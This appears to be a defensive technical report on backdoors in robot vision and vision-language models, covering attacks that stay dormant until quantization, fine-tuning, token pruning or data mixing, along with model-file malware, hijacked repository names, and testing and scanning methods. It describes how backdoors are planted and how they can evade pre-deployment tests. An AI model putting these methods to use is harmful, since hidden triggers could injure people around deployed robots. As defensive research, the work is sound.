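Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter with less precision. If the compressed format keeps only multiples of 0.1, for example, parameters of 0.36 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so two models that behave differently at full precision can become identical when compressed. An attacker can train a malicious model, then adjust its parameters until it behaves well at full precision, while keeping each one close enough to its old value that it still rounds to the same number. When the integrator compresses the adjusted model, the malicious behavior returns.

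*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that a backdoor in an image classifier can stay dormant until the model is quantized, meaning compressed by storing its parameters at lower precision. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues did the same with language models and GGUF, a popular compressed format that is harder to attack because it adjusts its rounding to the parameters in each block. In one test, the compressed models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision ones. Volunteers usually make and upload the GGUF versions of a model, and public repositories held more than 70,000 GGUF models at the time. A volunteer with no bad intentions could therefore activate a backdoor and distribute it. Robot systems such as CORE already use quantized models.

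The attacker doesn't need to know how the user will modify the model. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained language models to turn malicious after quantization, pruning (which deletes parameters) or merging with another model. The attack succeeded at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 combinations of model, modification method and payload. A 20% success rate is low for an attacker who needs reliability, but high enough to matter to an integrator.

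Fine-tuning can activate a backdoor too. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning while training a model for release, adjusting its weights so that unwanted advertising would appear only after a user fine-tuned it. Success depended heavily on the user's data. Fine-tuning on one general-purpose dataset barely activated the behaviour, while fine-tuning on a set of mathematics problems activated it in 65.3% of one model's answers.

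*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar effect in image models. The attacker first trains the model on both the user's likely task and the backdoor, then suppresses the backdoor before release. The user's fine-tuning on clean data brings it back. In the main test, the model classified aerial photographs, and the trigger made it answer "parking lot". The attack still worked when the attacker and the user had different collections of aerial photographs. It failed when the attacker had prepared for photographs of house numbers but the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, with only 0.04% of triggered images switching to the attacker's class.

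An attacker must therefore predict the integrator's task fairly well. Recognising kitchen hazards is a predictable task, but fine-tuning on it may weaken the planted behaviour. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these attacks weaken considerably when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour, and training on correct hazard lists conflicts directly with leaving out pans. The conflict would be smaller if none of the integrator's photographs showed the trigger mug.

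The last kind of activation leaves the model file unchanged. A vision-language model divides an image into many small pieces of information called visual tokens, and some software discards most of them to save time. NVIDIA's toolkit for running models on small devices has an option to do this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a backdoor into LLaVA that almost never appeared when the model used every token. With seven methods of discarding tokens, it appeared more than 92% of the time. CORE takes 4.1 seconds per image, which would give an integrator a strong reason to turn on such an option.

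| Study | Type of model | Later step | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qu-ANTI-zation* | Image classifier | Quantization to 4 bits | 9–29% | 96–100% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Language model | User's fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.1–65.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Image classifier | User's fine-tuning | 0.01% | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vision-language model | Discarding visual tokens | 0.26% | 93–99.8% |

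The two image attacks from 2026 used a computed pattern added to the image file as the trigger. None of the four studies in the table shows that an everyday object could trigger a backdoor that had stayed dormant until deployment.

### Data that are harmless until mixed

The kitchen company could also complete a backdoor by adding its own clean data. Clarke and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training, the network read only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. None of those digits had been given false labels. When the group added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.

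They offer a simple formula for the strength of the effect:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. q, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The group's illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of exactly the same kind (q = 1) raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

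An integrator's own kitchen photographs would closely resemble a supplier's poisoned ones. If the integrator trained a trial model on the purchased photographs alone, it might find little wrong, then create the backdoor by adding its own photographs to the training data. The trial would still be useful, because in the digit experiment the patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without clean data. A test that combined the trigger with the hazards shown in the poisoned photographs would probably expose the poisoning, but a test with other hazards could miss it.

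This danger applies to a company that buys data and trains on them. For a finished model, the developer has already mixed the data. In both cases, the integrator should test the model in its final form, after the adapter has been merged and fine-tuning and compression are complete, using the robot's speed settings. *All-in-One* gives similar advice. If the integrator later changes the model or these settings, the earlier results no longer cover the model on the robot.

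### Malicious code and hijacked names

Attackers already use model repositories, but the best-known incidents are software attacks that have little to do with what a model has learned. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that people have found many malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, a large public repository, including some used for phishing. Hugging Face responded with a scanner that checks files for dangerous operations, but its lists of permitted and forbidden operations cannot cover everything.

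*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more pieces of real malware in model files. One opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the computer that loaded the file. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the report.

Code of this kind could harm a robot, but an integrator can block it by using a file format such as safetensors. These formats store only numbers, so opening the file runs nothing. A backdoor still works just as well in a safetensors file because it consists of numbers.

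A hijacked name can deliver either kind of attack. Software often requests a model by its author and title, in the form "Author/ModelName". If the author deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the name and upload a different model at the same address. *Model Namespace Reuse*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes how this can give attackers control of systems that fetch models by name alone. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers demonstrated the risk on Google's Vertex AI platform. They reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but Unit 42 warns that the problem remains for anyone who relies on names. A robot that downloads its model again at every update could receive an altered one without any change to its own software.

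Planted behaviour is much harder to document than malware. An analyst can read a malicious program and see that it connects to someone's server. A model that misses a pan contains no such instruction, and the person who finds the fault may not be able to tell whether anyone intended it, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek-R1. Few confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that planted backdoors are rare.

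### Whether anyone would do it

A backdoor can injure someone only if an integrator uses an altered third-party model, the alteration survives until the robot is running, and the trigger is in view at the same time as the relevant hazard. Unless the trigger and hazard appear together by accident, someone must also want the injury or at least accept it.

The use of third-party models is the easiest of these conditions to establish. Every robotics group in the earlier comparison used a model that another organisation had trained. These groups were building research prototypes, so their choices are only a rough guide to commercial robots. The source of the download also matters, because an integrator who uses a stranger's compressed copy of Gemma, instead of downloading the model from Google's own account, has to trust the stranger as well as Google.

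The evidence that someone could alter a model is strong. Researchers have planted backdoors through training data, encoders, adapters and fine-tuning, usually with modest resources. It is less certain, but still plausible, that a backdoor would survive until deployment. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) places backdoors in the parts of a robot model that users' fine-tuning barely changes, while dormant attacks instead exploit the user's own changes. Both approaches require the attacker to guess what the integrator will do.

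Bringing the trigger and the hazard together is harder. An attacker who wants to harm a particular restaurant can carry the mug into its kitchen, but must first get the altered model into that restaurant's robot. An attacker who simply uploads a model cannot choose the victims, and needs a trigger that will appear near hazards by chance. If the model ran on 1,000 robots, and each had a 1% chance per year of seeing the trigger beside the right hazard, about ten such encounters would occur a year. Only some would injure someone, because the robot also has to be moving towards the hazard.

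Motive is the weakest part of the argument. The malware found in model files is mostly designed to benefit attackers quickly, for example by stealing passwords or taking over computers. It is harder to see how an attacker would profit from a robot that occasionally fails to detect a pan, although extortion, sabotage of a competitor and attacks by a hostile state are all conceivable.

A sceptic can add that anyone who wants to cause an accident has simpler methods. A person who can place a mug in the kitchen can also loosen a bolt or disable the emergency stop. They could also hold up a printed message, as in Samarakoon and colleagues' tests. An attacker who can persuade an integrator to open a file could hide ordinary malware in it and take control of the robot directly.

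Physical sabotage, malware and backdoored models suit different attackers. An attacker who loosens bolts must visit every robot, while one uploaded backdoored model can reach every integrator who trusts the file. Malware can spread just as widely, but scanners search for it, and an investigator may recover it after an accident. An attacker who wants to reach many robots, or to make an accident look like an ordinary error, therefore has a reason to prefer a backdoor.

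The sceptic is probably right about an attack on a single restaurant. The counterargument is stronger for widely used models, where one alteration could affect many sites and nobody would connect the accidents. An integrator with little time should still deal with malicious files and insecure accounts first, because attackers already exploit them and the precautions are inexpensive. Some of these precautions also block part of the route by which a backdoored model could reach the integrator.

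### What signatures and records can prove

The simplest precaution is to check a file's hash, a short string computed from its contents. Changing a single parameter produces a different hash. If the kitchen company records the hash of the model it tested, its robots can reject any file that doesn't match, including one from a hijacked repository. A matching hash shows only that two files are identical, so it offers no protection if the model already had a backdoor when the company recorded its hash.

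A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key released this file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show how the model behaves. If poisoned images entered the training data, or an employee altered the weights before release, the developer would sign the model without knowing it had a backdoor.

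If the kitchen company requires a valid signature from Google on its base model, it will detect a copy of Gemma that a stranger has altered and republished under Google's name. But Google's signature doesn't cover the separate adapter, which has a different author and could contain a backdoor. That author could sign the adapter too, but if the company doesn't know the author, the signature only proves that this unknown person made it.

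Compression creates a new file, so the original signature no longer applies. The company can compress the signed original itself or, if the method gives the same result every time, run the same version of the volunteer's software and compare the hashes. Both approaches rule out tampering by the volunteer, but they don't protect against an original designed to turn malicious when compressed. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, only a software setting changes, so the file on the robot is identical to the one the company tested. The company therefore needs to record its settings as well as its hashes.

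Lineage records list the base model, datasets and training steps from which the model descends. An AI bill of materials is a similar list for a whole product, and can include the encoder, the adapters, the compression method and the software that runs the model. An integrator can use it to spot omissions, such as an adapter with no stated training data, and then ask for the data or choose another adapter. But a malicious supplier can leave the poisoned dataset off the list, and the signature on the list will still be valid.

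These records are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular vision encoder, an integrator with a complete bill of materials can identify the affected robots the same day. Without one, the integrator would have to work out which of its models contain that encoder, possibly under several names.

An integrator that uses a hosted model has no file to hash, so it cannot directly verify the provider's promise that the model behind a version name has not changed. Someone can also plant a backdoor in a hosted model without breaking into the provider. BEAT did this to GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and a contractor who sets up a fine-tuned model for the kitchen company could do the same. The company can ask for the training examples and repeat the fine-tuning under its own account, but it has to rely on the provider's word and its own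 tests for the base model.

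## Testing a model with images before relying on it

Signatures and records help an integrator trace where a model came from, but they don't show how it behaves when a particular mug is on the counter. The integrator can test this by giving the model images and checking its answers. The test doesn't require access to the weights, so it also works for hosted models. The integrator should test the model in its final form, because some backdoors stay dormant until a later step.

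### What random scenes can show

Suppose the kitchen company photographs n scenes, each with a known hazard, and the model lists the hazard every time. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a perfect result is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

A model that fails in a fraction p of scenes has a 5% chance of passing all n test scenes when pn is about 3. A perfect result therefore gives the company 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 scenes, the limit is 0.1%.

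The scenes have to be independent of one another. The thousands of images that CORE processes in a shift might show only a few dozen arrangements of the kitchen, and the limit on failures depends on the number of arrangements. The scenes also have to resemble the ones the robot will encounter, because a test in a tidy kitchen puts no limit on failures in a crowded one.

A model is unlikely to catch every hazard in a test. One with GPT-4o's miss rate of 7.5% would miss about 225 hazards in 3,000 scenes. From that result, the company could estimate only that the true rate was between roughly 6.6% and 8.4%, and a backdoor with a rare trigger would add too few misses to push the rate outside that range.

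If the trigger mug and a hot pan appear together in one scene in 10,000, then 10,000 random scenes will miss the combination with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

With 30,000 scenes, the probability that the trigger never appears falls to about 0.05. But if it appears once, it causes only one omission. The model would also make about 750 ordinary omissions in 10,000 scenes with hazards, so the company would have no reason to examine the one in its results that the trigger caused.

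If the attacker keeps the trigger mug out of the kitchen until the test is over, it never appears in the test set, and adding more scenes will not reveal the backdoor.

Testing on random scenes still helps protect against accidents. If the kitchen stays as it was during the test, a combination that appears once in 10,000 scenes can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate.

### Adding one object at a time

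A paired test checks for triggers directly. The company starts with a photograph in which the model lists the hot pan, adds a mug without covering the pan, and asks the model again. The mug doesn't affect the pan, so the model should still list the pan.

In metamorphic testing, software engineers change an input in a way that should leave part of the output unchanged, then check that it does. Wang and Su (2019) applied this to object detectors in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, using a program called MetaOD. MetaOD cuts objects out of some photographs and pastes them into others, usually close to an existing object but never overlapping one. It then compares the detector's bounding boxes for the edited and original photographs, ignoring any for the pasted object.

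For a robot, the test could run as follows:

1. Photograph a scene with one known hazard, using the robot's own camera. Query the model five times and keep the photograph only if the hazard is on every list.
2. Add one object that should not affect the hazard. This rules out a lid on the pan, which changes the correct answer.
3. Check that the object covers no part of the hazard.
4. Query the model again and run its answer through the rest of the robot's software, reusing the original depth data, since the hazard has not moved.
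5. Compare the two maps of where the robot may go.

The edited scene passes if the hazard keeps its class and the new map still closes most of the area that the old one closed around the hazard, say at least 95%. Extra constraints are acceptable because the new object may itself be a hazard. Comparing maps instead of hazard lists also catches partial relabelling. In the earlier example, where part of a spill was relabelled as floor, the spill was still on the list but only a third of the liquid remained marked.

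Models without a backdoor fail such tests too. Wang and Su tested eight ordinary detectors, four of them commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The added object changed the other detections in 38,345 of 292,206 images, with failure rates from 10.5% to 15.6%. Those rates are probably higher than random placement would give, since MetaOD searches for positions that cause errors. In a preliminary trial, pasting a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 at random positions.

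Vision-language models have a similar weakness. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added up to four objects to photographs of a single animal, vehicle or instrument. Four open-weight models became less accurate as the added objects grew larger or more numerous. Objects associated with a different answer reduced accuracy the most. One model classified a fish correctly until the group added a tyre, then answered "vehicle". *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant pictures lower accuracy even when a model correctly identifies which picture the question is about.

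The company therefore can't treat every missed hazard as a sign of tampering, but it can look for an object that repeatedly makes the model miss the same hazard. A test with 2,000 objects, 20 hazard classes and 10 placements of each object would cover 40,000 combinations of object and hazard. If a model without a backdoor misses 7.5% of hazards at random, it has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of missing a given hazard in six or more of an object's ten placements. A threshold of six misses would therefore raise about one false alarm in the whole test. A backdoor that works 95% of the time would almost certainly reach that threshold, and one that works 60% of the time would reach it in 63% of tests.

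Real misses are less random than that, because a large or confusing object may distract the model wherever it is placed. When a combination reaches the threshold, the company can repeat the test with a plain grey box, the same size as the mug, in the same places. If the pan also disappears from the list with the box, the likely cause is distraction or a blocked view. If the pan disappears only with the mug, the company should try similar mugs, and then put the real mug in the kitchen.

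Repeat queries matter because many models generate text partly at random, so the same picture can produce different lists. If the software turns the randomness off, all five queries will return the same answer, and the company should vary the camera position slightly instead.

### What the test costs

The test above requires 2,000 × 20 × 10 = 400,000 images. At one image per second, the queries take about 111 hours, or less than five days. Testing all 1,999,000 pairs of objects would require almost 400 million images and take about 12.7 years at the same rate.

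Putting several objects into each picture reduces the work. If the model still lists the pan when ten new objects are in view, all ten pass at once, and so do the 45 pairs they form. If the model leaves out the pan, the company can remove half the objects at a time until it finds the cause.

| Test | Images | Time at 1 second per image | Time at CORE's 4.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 30,000 | 8 hours | 34 hours |
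| Every object, one per image | 400,000 | 111 hours | 19 days |
| Every object, ten per image | 40,000 | 11 hours | 46 hours |
| Every pair, one pair per image | 399.8 million | 12.7 years | 52 years |
| Every pair, ten objects per image | At least 8.9 million | 103 days | 1.2 years |

Ten extra objects distract a model more than one does, so the shortcut causes more false alarms. It could also hide a real backdoor, since the backdoor that Ni and colleagues planted in a driving model was more likely to fail in complicated scenes. Crowded pictures are a reasonable first test for pairs of objects, which the company could hardly test any other way, but single objects are better tested one per picture.

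Making the images may take longer than querying the model. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes using an image-editing model to alter one object or attribute in each of 5,079 pictures. The run took 16.94 hours with two parallel workers, cost about 643 yuan, and produced 4,396 successful edits. At that rate, 400,000 usable images would take 64 days and cost about 58,500 yuan (roughly $8,000), though more workers would shorten the time. The price is modest for a company that sells many robots of the same design, but a workshop that installs one arm might not pay it.

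### Whether edited pictures are good enough

Crudely pasting an object into a photograph is easy, but a model may react to the editing itself. Bae and colleagues found that pasted objects led models to generate comments that the photograph might be a composite. They switched to a Google image-editing model that blends the new object into the scene. People then checked the results and rejected any picture in which the original object had changed, the new object covered it, or the wrong object had appeared. Bae and colleagues had to remake only 367 of 48,600 pictures.

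An editor can also change parts of the picture it should have left alone. If it adds a mug but also makes the pan look like a plate, the model's new answer is correct and the test is invalid. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check that marks the region where the edit should be, lines up the two pictures to remove small shifts, and measures how much has changed elsewhere. The company could discard any picture with a visible change at the hazard.

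An image model that adds an object to a photograph leaves traces throughout the image, even when the edit is careful. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) controls for this by also passing the unedited photographs through the model, with an instruction to reproduce the scene unchanged. Both pictures in a comparison then come from the same model, and the added object is the main difference between them.

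Generated pictures can also misstate how often a model fails. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,512 generated household scenes, each with one safe instruction and one unsafe one. In one scene, lighting a candle on the coffee table was safe, but moving the lit candle to a windowsill near the curtains was not. A model got a pair right only if it judged both instructions correctly. GPT-5.2, since superseded, was right on 15.7% of the generated pairs and 30.0% of a separate set of 50 pairs with real photographs. Part of this gap may come from the instructions, which also differed between the two sets. Models that recognised more of the dangers in generated scenes also tended to recognise more in real ones (a correlation of 0.86 across 13 models). The generated scenes were therefore a fair guide to which models were better, but not to their actual error rates.

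There is encouraging evidence that edited pictures can reveal backdoors, since the backdoor that Ni and colleagues planted responded to both edited and real balloons. The choice of camera may matter more. Wang, Pan and colleagues trained a backdoor into a small model, and it worked less often with robot cameras than with the phone that had taken its training photographs. A test with a camera other than the robot's could therefore miss a backdoor that works on the robot.

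The company can settle doubts by testing with real objects. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* that synthetic images are the only practical option because hazardous scenes are unsafe to set up. That is true of a chemical fire, but kitchen hazards are easier to stage safely. A cold pan on an unlit stove can look the same as a hot one to a colour camera, and water can stand in for oil on the floor. If each placement takes 30 seconds, one person can put 200 objects in ten places each in about 17 hours. That covers only one hazard, so it makes sense to start with the objects most likely to be near it.

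### Which objects to include

The robot's own camera footage is a better source of test objects than a general list of 2,000 household objects, which would include many that never enter a restaurant kitchen and leave out the supplier's branded oil tins. The company can record for a few weeks, collect everything that appears, and add things that arrive only occasionally, such as holiday decorations, repair tools and visitors' bags. It should include several versions of common objects. A test with one white mug is weak evidence about a mug with a logo, and the packet of cookies that Zhou and colleagues used as a trigger usually stopped working when its size changed after training.

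Placement should vary too. A trigger may work only when it is close to the hazard, as in the first version of Lan and colleagues' attack on street scenes, or only when it appears large in the image. Ten placements might include two beside the hazard, several across the counter and a few in the background.

How much protection the list gives depends on the attacker. Someone who uploads an altered model for anyone to download needs a trigger that turns up near hazards without being placed there, and a thorough list from the site has a good chance of including it. But an attacker who targets one restaurant can carry in an object that has never been there, which even a much longer list would miss.

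Some triggers would not be on any list of objects. *FreqDoor* (2026) describes a trigger hidden in an image's frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns of light and dark that make it up. *BackdoorVLM* cites work on dual-key backdoors, which need one trigger in the picture and another in the text. Dual-key backdoors are easier to test for, because a constraint-extraction model always receives the same instruction and the company only has to use that exact wording in its tests. In theory, an attacker can also build a backdoor that no practical number of queries would reveal.

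The company should keep its list and photographs private. An attacker who knows which 2,000 objects the company tests can choose a trigger object that isn't on the list, or train the model to behave normally on the test photographs.

### Robot safety benchmarks as acceptance tests

An integrator might hope to replace this work with a published benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers. The best-known series for robots is Google DeepMind's ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced it to measure how well general-purpose models understand physical safety, and used it to compare written rules of conduct for robots.

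*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the earlier version of the benchmark with ASIMOV-2.0. It has 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos, both based on injury reports from US hospitals, and 164 generated images that each come with a limit on what the robot can do. For example, the model is told that the robot can't lift more than 20 kg and has to point to the objects the robot may pick up. It fails if any point lands on a forbidden object. The models tested in September 2025 failed on 38.6% to 75% of these images. Across the benchmark, smaller models that could run on a robot generally did worse than larger ones.

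Those results are useful for rejecting a weak model, but a good score would be weaker evidence than it seems. Even a model that made no mistakes on the 164 images could have a failure rate of up to 3/164, or 1.8%, on images of the same kind. That limit would not apply to images with a trigger that isn't in the benchmark.

ASIMOV-Agentic, a later version announced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *ARC* (2026) calls this benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it does not certify a whole robot or determine what that robot may do at a given site. ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed on 10 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), it measures resistance to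 jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules, and Google reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. A jailbreak works through what someone asks the model to do, so a high score is not evidence of how the model will behave when it sees a backdoor trigger, such as a mug on the counter.

Other groups have built benchmarks closer to constraint extraction. *TSHA* (2026) uses generated, downloaded and newly taken pictures to test whether models can find hazards in homes. It also describes SafeAgentBench, which has 750 samples in ten hazard categories. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) lists many more, including AGENTSAFE, which tests whether hostile instructions can lead a robot into dangerous actions. RoboSpoof changes what the camera sees. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* ("One blurry spot on the camera and an AI robot grabs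 a knife"; Antipov, 2026) reports that visual tricks worked to some extent on all five systems tested. These attacks did not involve planting anything in the systems beforehand.

None of these benchmarks appears to test for triggers. GuardianBench comes closest, since it compares pairs of nearly identical cases, as a trigger test would. But it changes the instruction within each pair, and a trigger test would change the picture instead. *BackdoorVLM* does contain triggers, but it measures how effective known attacks are on models that the researchers altered themselves. An integrator can't use it to check whether a downloaded model has an unknown trigger.

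A supplier can also raise a benchmark score without making the model trustworthy. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on only 200 additional examples, and its failure rate on the constraint images dropped below that of every major model they compared. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,418 of their own examples. On the remaining examples, its share of correct pairs rose from 27.7% to 90.8%. Someone who plants a backdoor could train the model the same way and advertise the score.

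The benchmarks' pictures may be more useful to an integrator than their scores. The pictures show hazards that people have already labelled, including some that would be dangerous to stage. An integrator could turn each picture into a paired test just by adding the objects from its own site.

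## Inspecting and repairing the model itself

Testing a model with images reveals a backdoor only if one of the images contains the trigger object. An integrator who has the model's weights can also run an automated search for the trigger, look for traces of a backdoor inside the network, and try to remove the backdoor.

### What access to the weights adds

The main benefit of having the model's weights is being able to compute the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each input value would affect the model's answer. A 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image has three million colour values. Someone who can only send images and read answers would need about three million queries to find out how much each value matters for the word "pan" in the answer. With the weights, a single backward calculation through the network gives all three million figures.

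The integrator can also read the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. A backdoored model might output an ordinary-looking hazard list while its activations show that it has detected the trigger.

### Searching for a small trigger

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the best-known version, applies it to image classifiers. One of the paper's examples is a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol is in the picture.

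The method relies on a backdoor being a shortcut. To make an honest classifier call every photograph a plate, someone would have to change a large part of each picture. In a backdoored classifier, a small trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest change that moves all images into a given class, and repeats the search for every class. It adds a pattern p to an image x through a mask m:

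x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original picture remains, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each class t, the method adjusts m and p to

minimise the average of ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁ over a set of clean images

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class t, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.02, allowed 300 steps per class, and stopped early if the model's average confidence in class t reached 99%.

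The last step compares the mask sizes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the score, called the anomaly index:

anomaly index = |s_min − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

s_min is the size of the smallest mask, and MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. According to *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), an index above 2 indicates a backdoor with 95% confidence.

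Suppose a classifier has seven classes, and the search finds masks of 14, 88, 95, 102, 105, 110 and 120 pixels. The median is 102 and the MAD is 8, so the index for the 14-pixel mask is 88/11.9, or about 7.4. That mask's class is almost certainly the attacker's target. If the attacker's trigger had needed 80 pixels instead, the index would be only 22/11.9, or about 1.9, and the model would pass.

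Neural Cleanse can also raise false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a pattern that Neural Cleanse found for the class "airplane", which nobody had poisoned. The pattern worked almost perfectly as a trigger, but it resembled an aeroplane, so the model was arguably right to label images containing it as airplanes. The same paper notes that the search can get stuck and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, add that such methods assume a fixed pattern in the image, so they miss triggers like a change of artistic style.

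Compressing a model can also change the result of a scan. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* describes classifiers whose backdoor appears only after compression. Before compression, the anomaly index stayed below 2 whenever the search was stable. After compression, it was always above 2 for four combinations of network and dataset. An integrator should therefore scan both the original download and the compressed file that will run on the robot.

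### Why hazard lists and mugs are harder

A hazard list is free text, so it has no fixed set of classes to try one by one. Even 20 hazard classes allow 2²⁰ possible lists, or about a million, before counting different wordings and regions.

The integrator can narrow the search because it knows which payload it fears. For each hazard k, it could look for a pattern that makes the model return the correct list without that hazard:

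minimise the average of ℓ(f(x′), correct list without k) + λ‖m‖₁

That takes 20 searches instead of a million. It is a possible adaptation of Neural Cleanse, not an established method, and would need two safeguards. The mask must stay off the pan, or the search will just cover the pan. The loss must also count "frying pan", "skillet" and "hot surface" as the same hazard, or the search will find a pattern that changes only the wording.

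Object-shaped triggers are a more serious problem. At half a metre, the mug from the earlier example is 96 pixels wide. A square of that width covers about 9,200 pixels, or 0.9% of a 1,000 by 1,000 image. Tao and colleagues found a patch of the same relative size that fooled an image classifier with no planted backdoor. If the integrator's search can set every pixel in an area that large, it may also find a working pattern in a model with no backdoor. A stricter size limit could exclude the real mug.

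*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on such triggers. TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, a US intelligence agency that funds research. From 2020, it gave competing teams mixtures of clean and backdoored models and scored how well the teams could tell them apart. In 2024, the programme's evaluators also entered an outside competition whose organisers had planted 16 backdoors in one image classifier. Four used patches as triggers, and eight used ordinary objects such as a fork, a chair or a potted plant.

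The evaluators first used trigger inversion to produce a pattern. A second model described the pattern in words, and an image generator used the description to make it look more natural. The organisers showed the resulting pictures to 100 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options. Of these, 85% identified the fork, 88% the sandwich and only 3% the apple. A search can therefore sometimes produce a recognisable picture of an everyday object used as a trigger. However, the object triggers worked on only 18% to 43% of images, compared with 92% to 98% for the patches.

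### Scanners for vision encoders

A vision encoder has no classes, so Neural Cleanse can't scan it directly. Jia and colleagues instead ran the method on classifiers built on their backdoored encoders, and the anomaly index was always below 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor.

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) introduced DECREE, a scanner for this case. It searches for a small pattern that makes the encoder produce nearly the same output for many different images, so it needs clean images but no labels. A backdoored encoder usually requires a much smaller pattern than a clean one. DECREE classified more than 95% of encoders correctly in most tests. It caught all 12 backdoored CLIP encoders in five of six tests and nine of 12 in the other, with no false alarms among 12 clean CLIP encoders.

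These results cover attacks that make every triggered picture look like one target. An attacker who wants to hide only the pan has to leave the rest of the kitchen recognisable, so the encoder's outputs for different triggered kitchens would still differ, and DECREE might miss such a backdoor.

A newer scanner, AMDET, examines whole CLIP-type image-and-text models. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports F1 scores between 88% and 93% on three such models; the score falls with both missed backdoors and false alarms. A scan took roughly four to six minutes. However, the tests covered attacks on the text side of these models, whereas a robot's instruction is fixed and its trigger is in the picture.

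### Scanners for object detectors

Object detectors can be backdoored in more ways, because a backdoor might turn any class into any other and affect any of the boxes in an image. With 80 classes, there are 6,320 ordered pairs of source and target classes. In one TrojAI round, teams had ten minutes to scan each object detector, while existing methods such as Neural Cleanse took 50 hours on average.

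ODSCAN, published in 2024, reduced scanning time to a few hundred seconds. It uses a few clean images to select the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it places a trial trigger near an object of the first class and adjusts the trigger to make the detector report the second. After a few steps, it drops the bounding boxes that have hardly responded to the trigger and concentrates on the rest. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon, because a detector's trigger usually has to be something a person can put in the scene.

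Reese and colleagues report that ODSCAN averaged 94% accuracy on 304 clean and 290 backdoored detectors, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classifiers. The hardest problem for ODSCAN was that clean detectors can be fooled too. A patch computed for a clean detector can work more than half the time, while a reconstruction of a real trigger may work only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also considers the detector's confidence in each wrong box.

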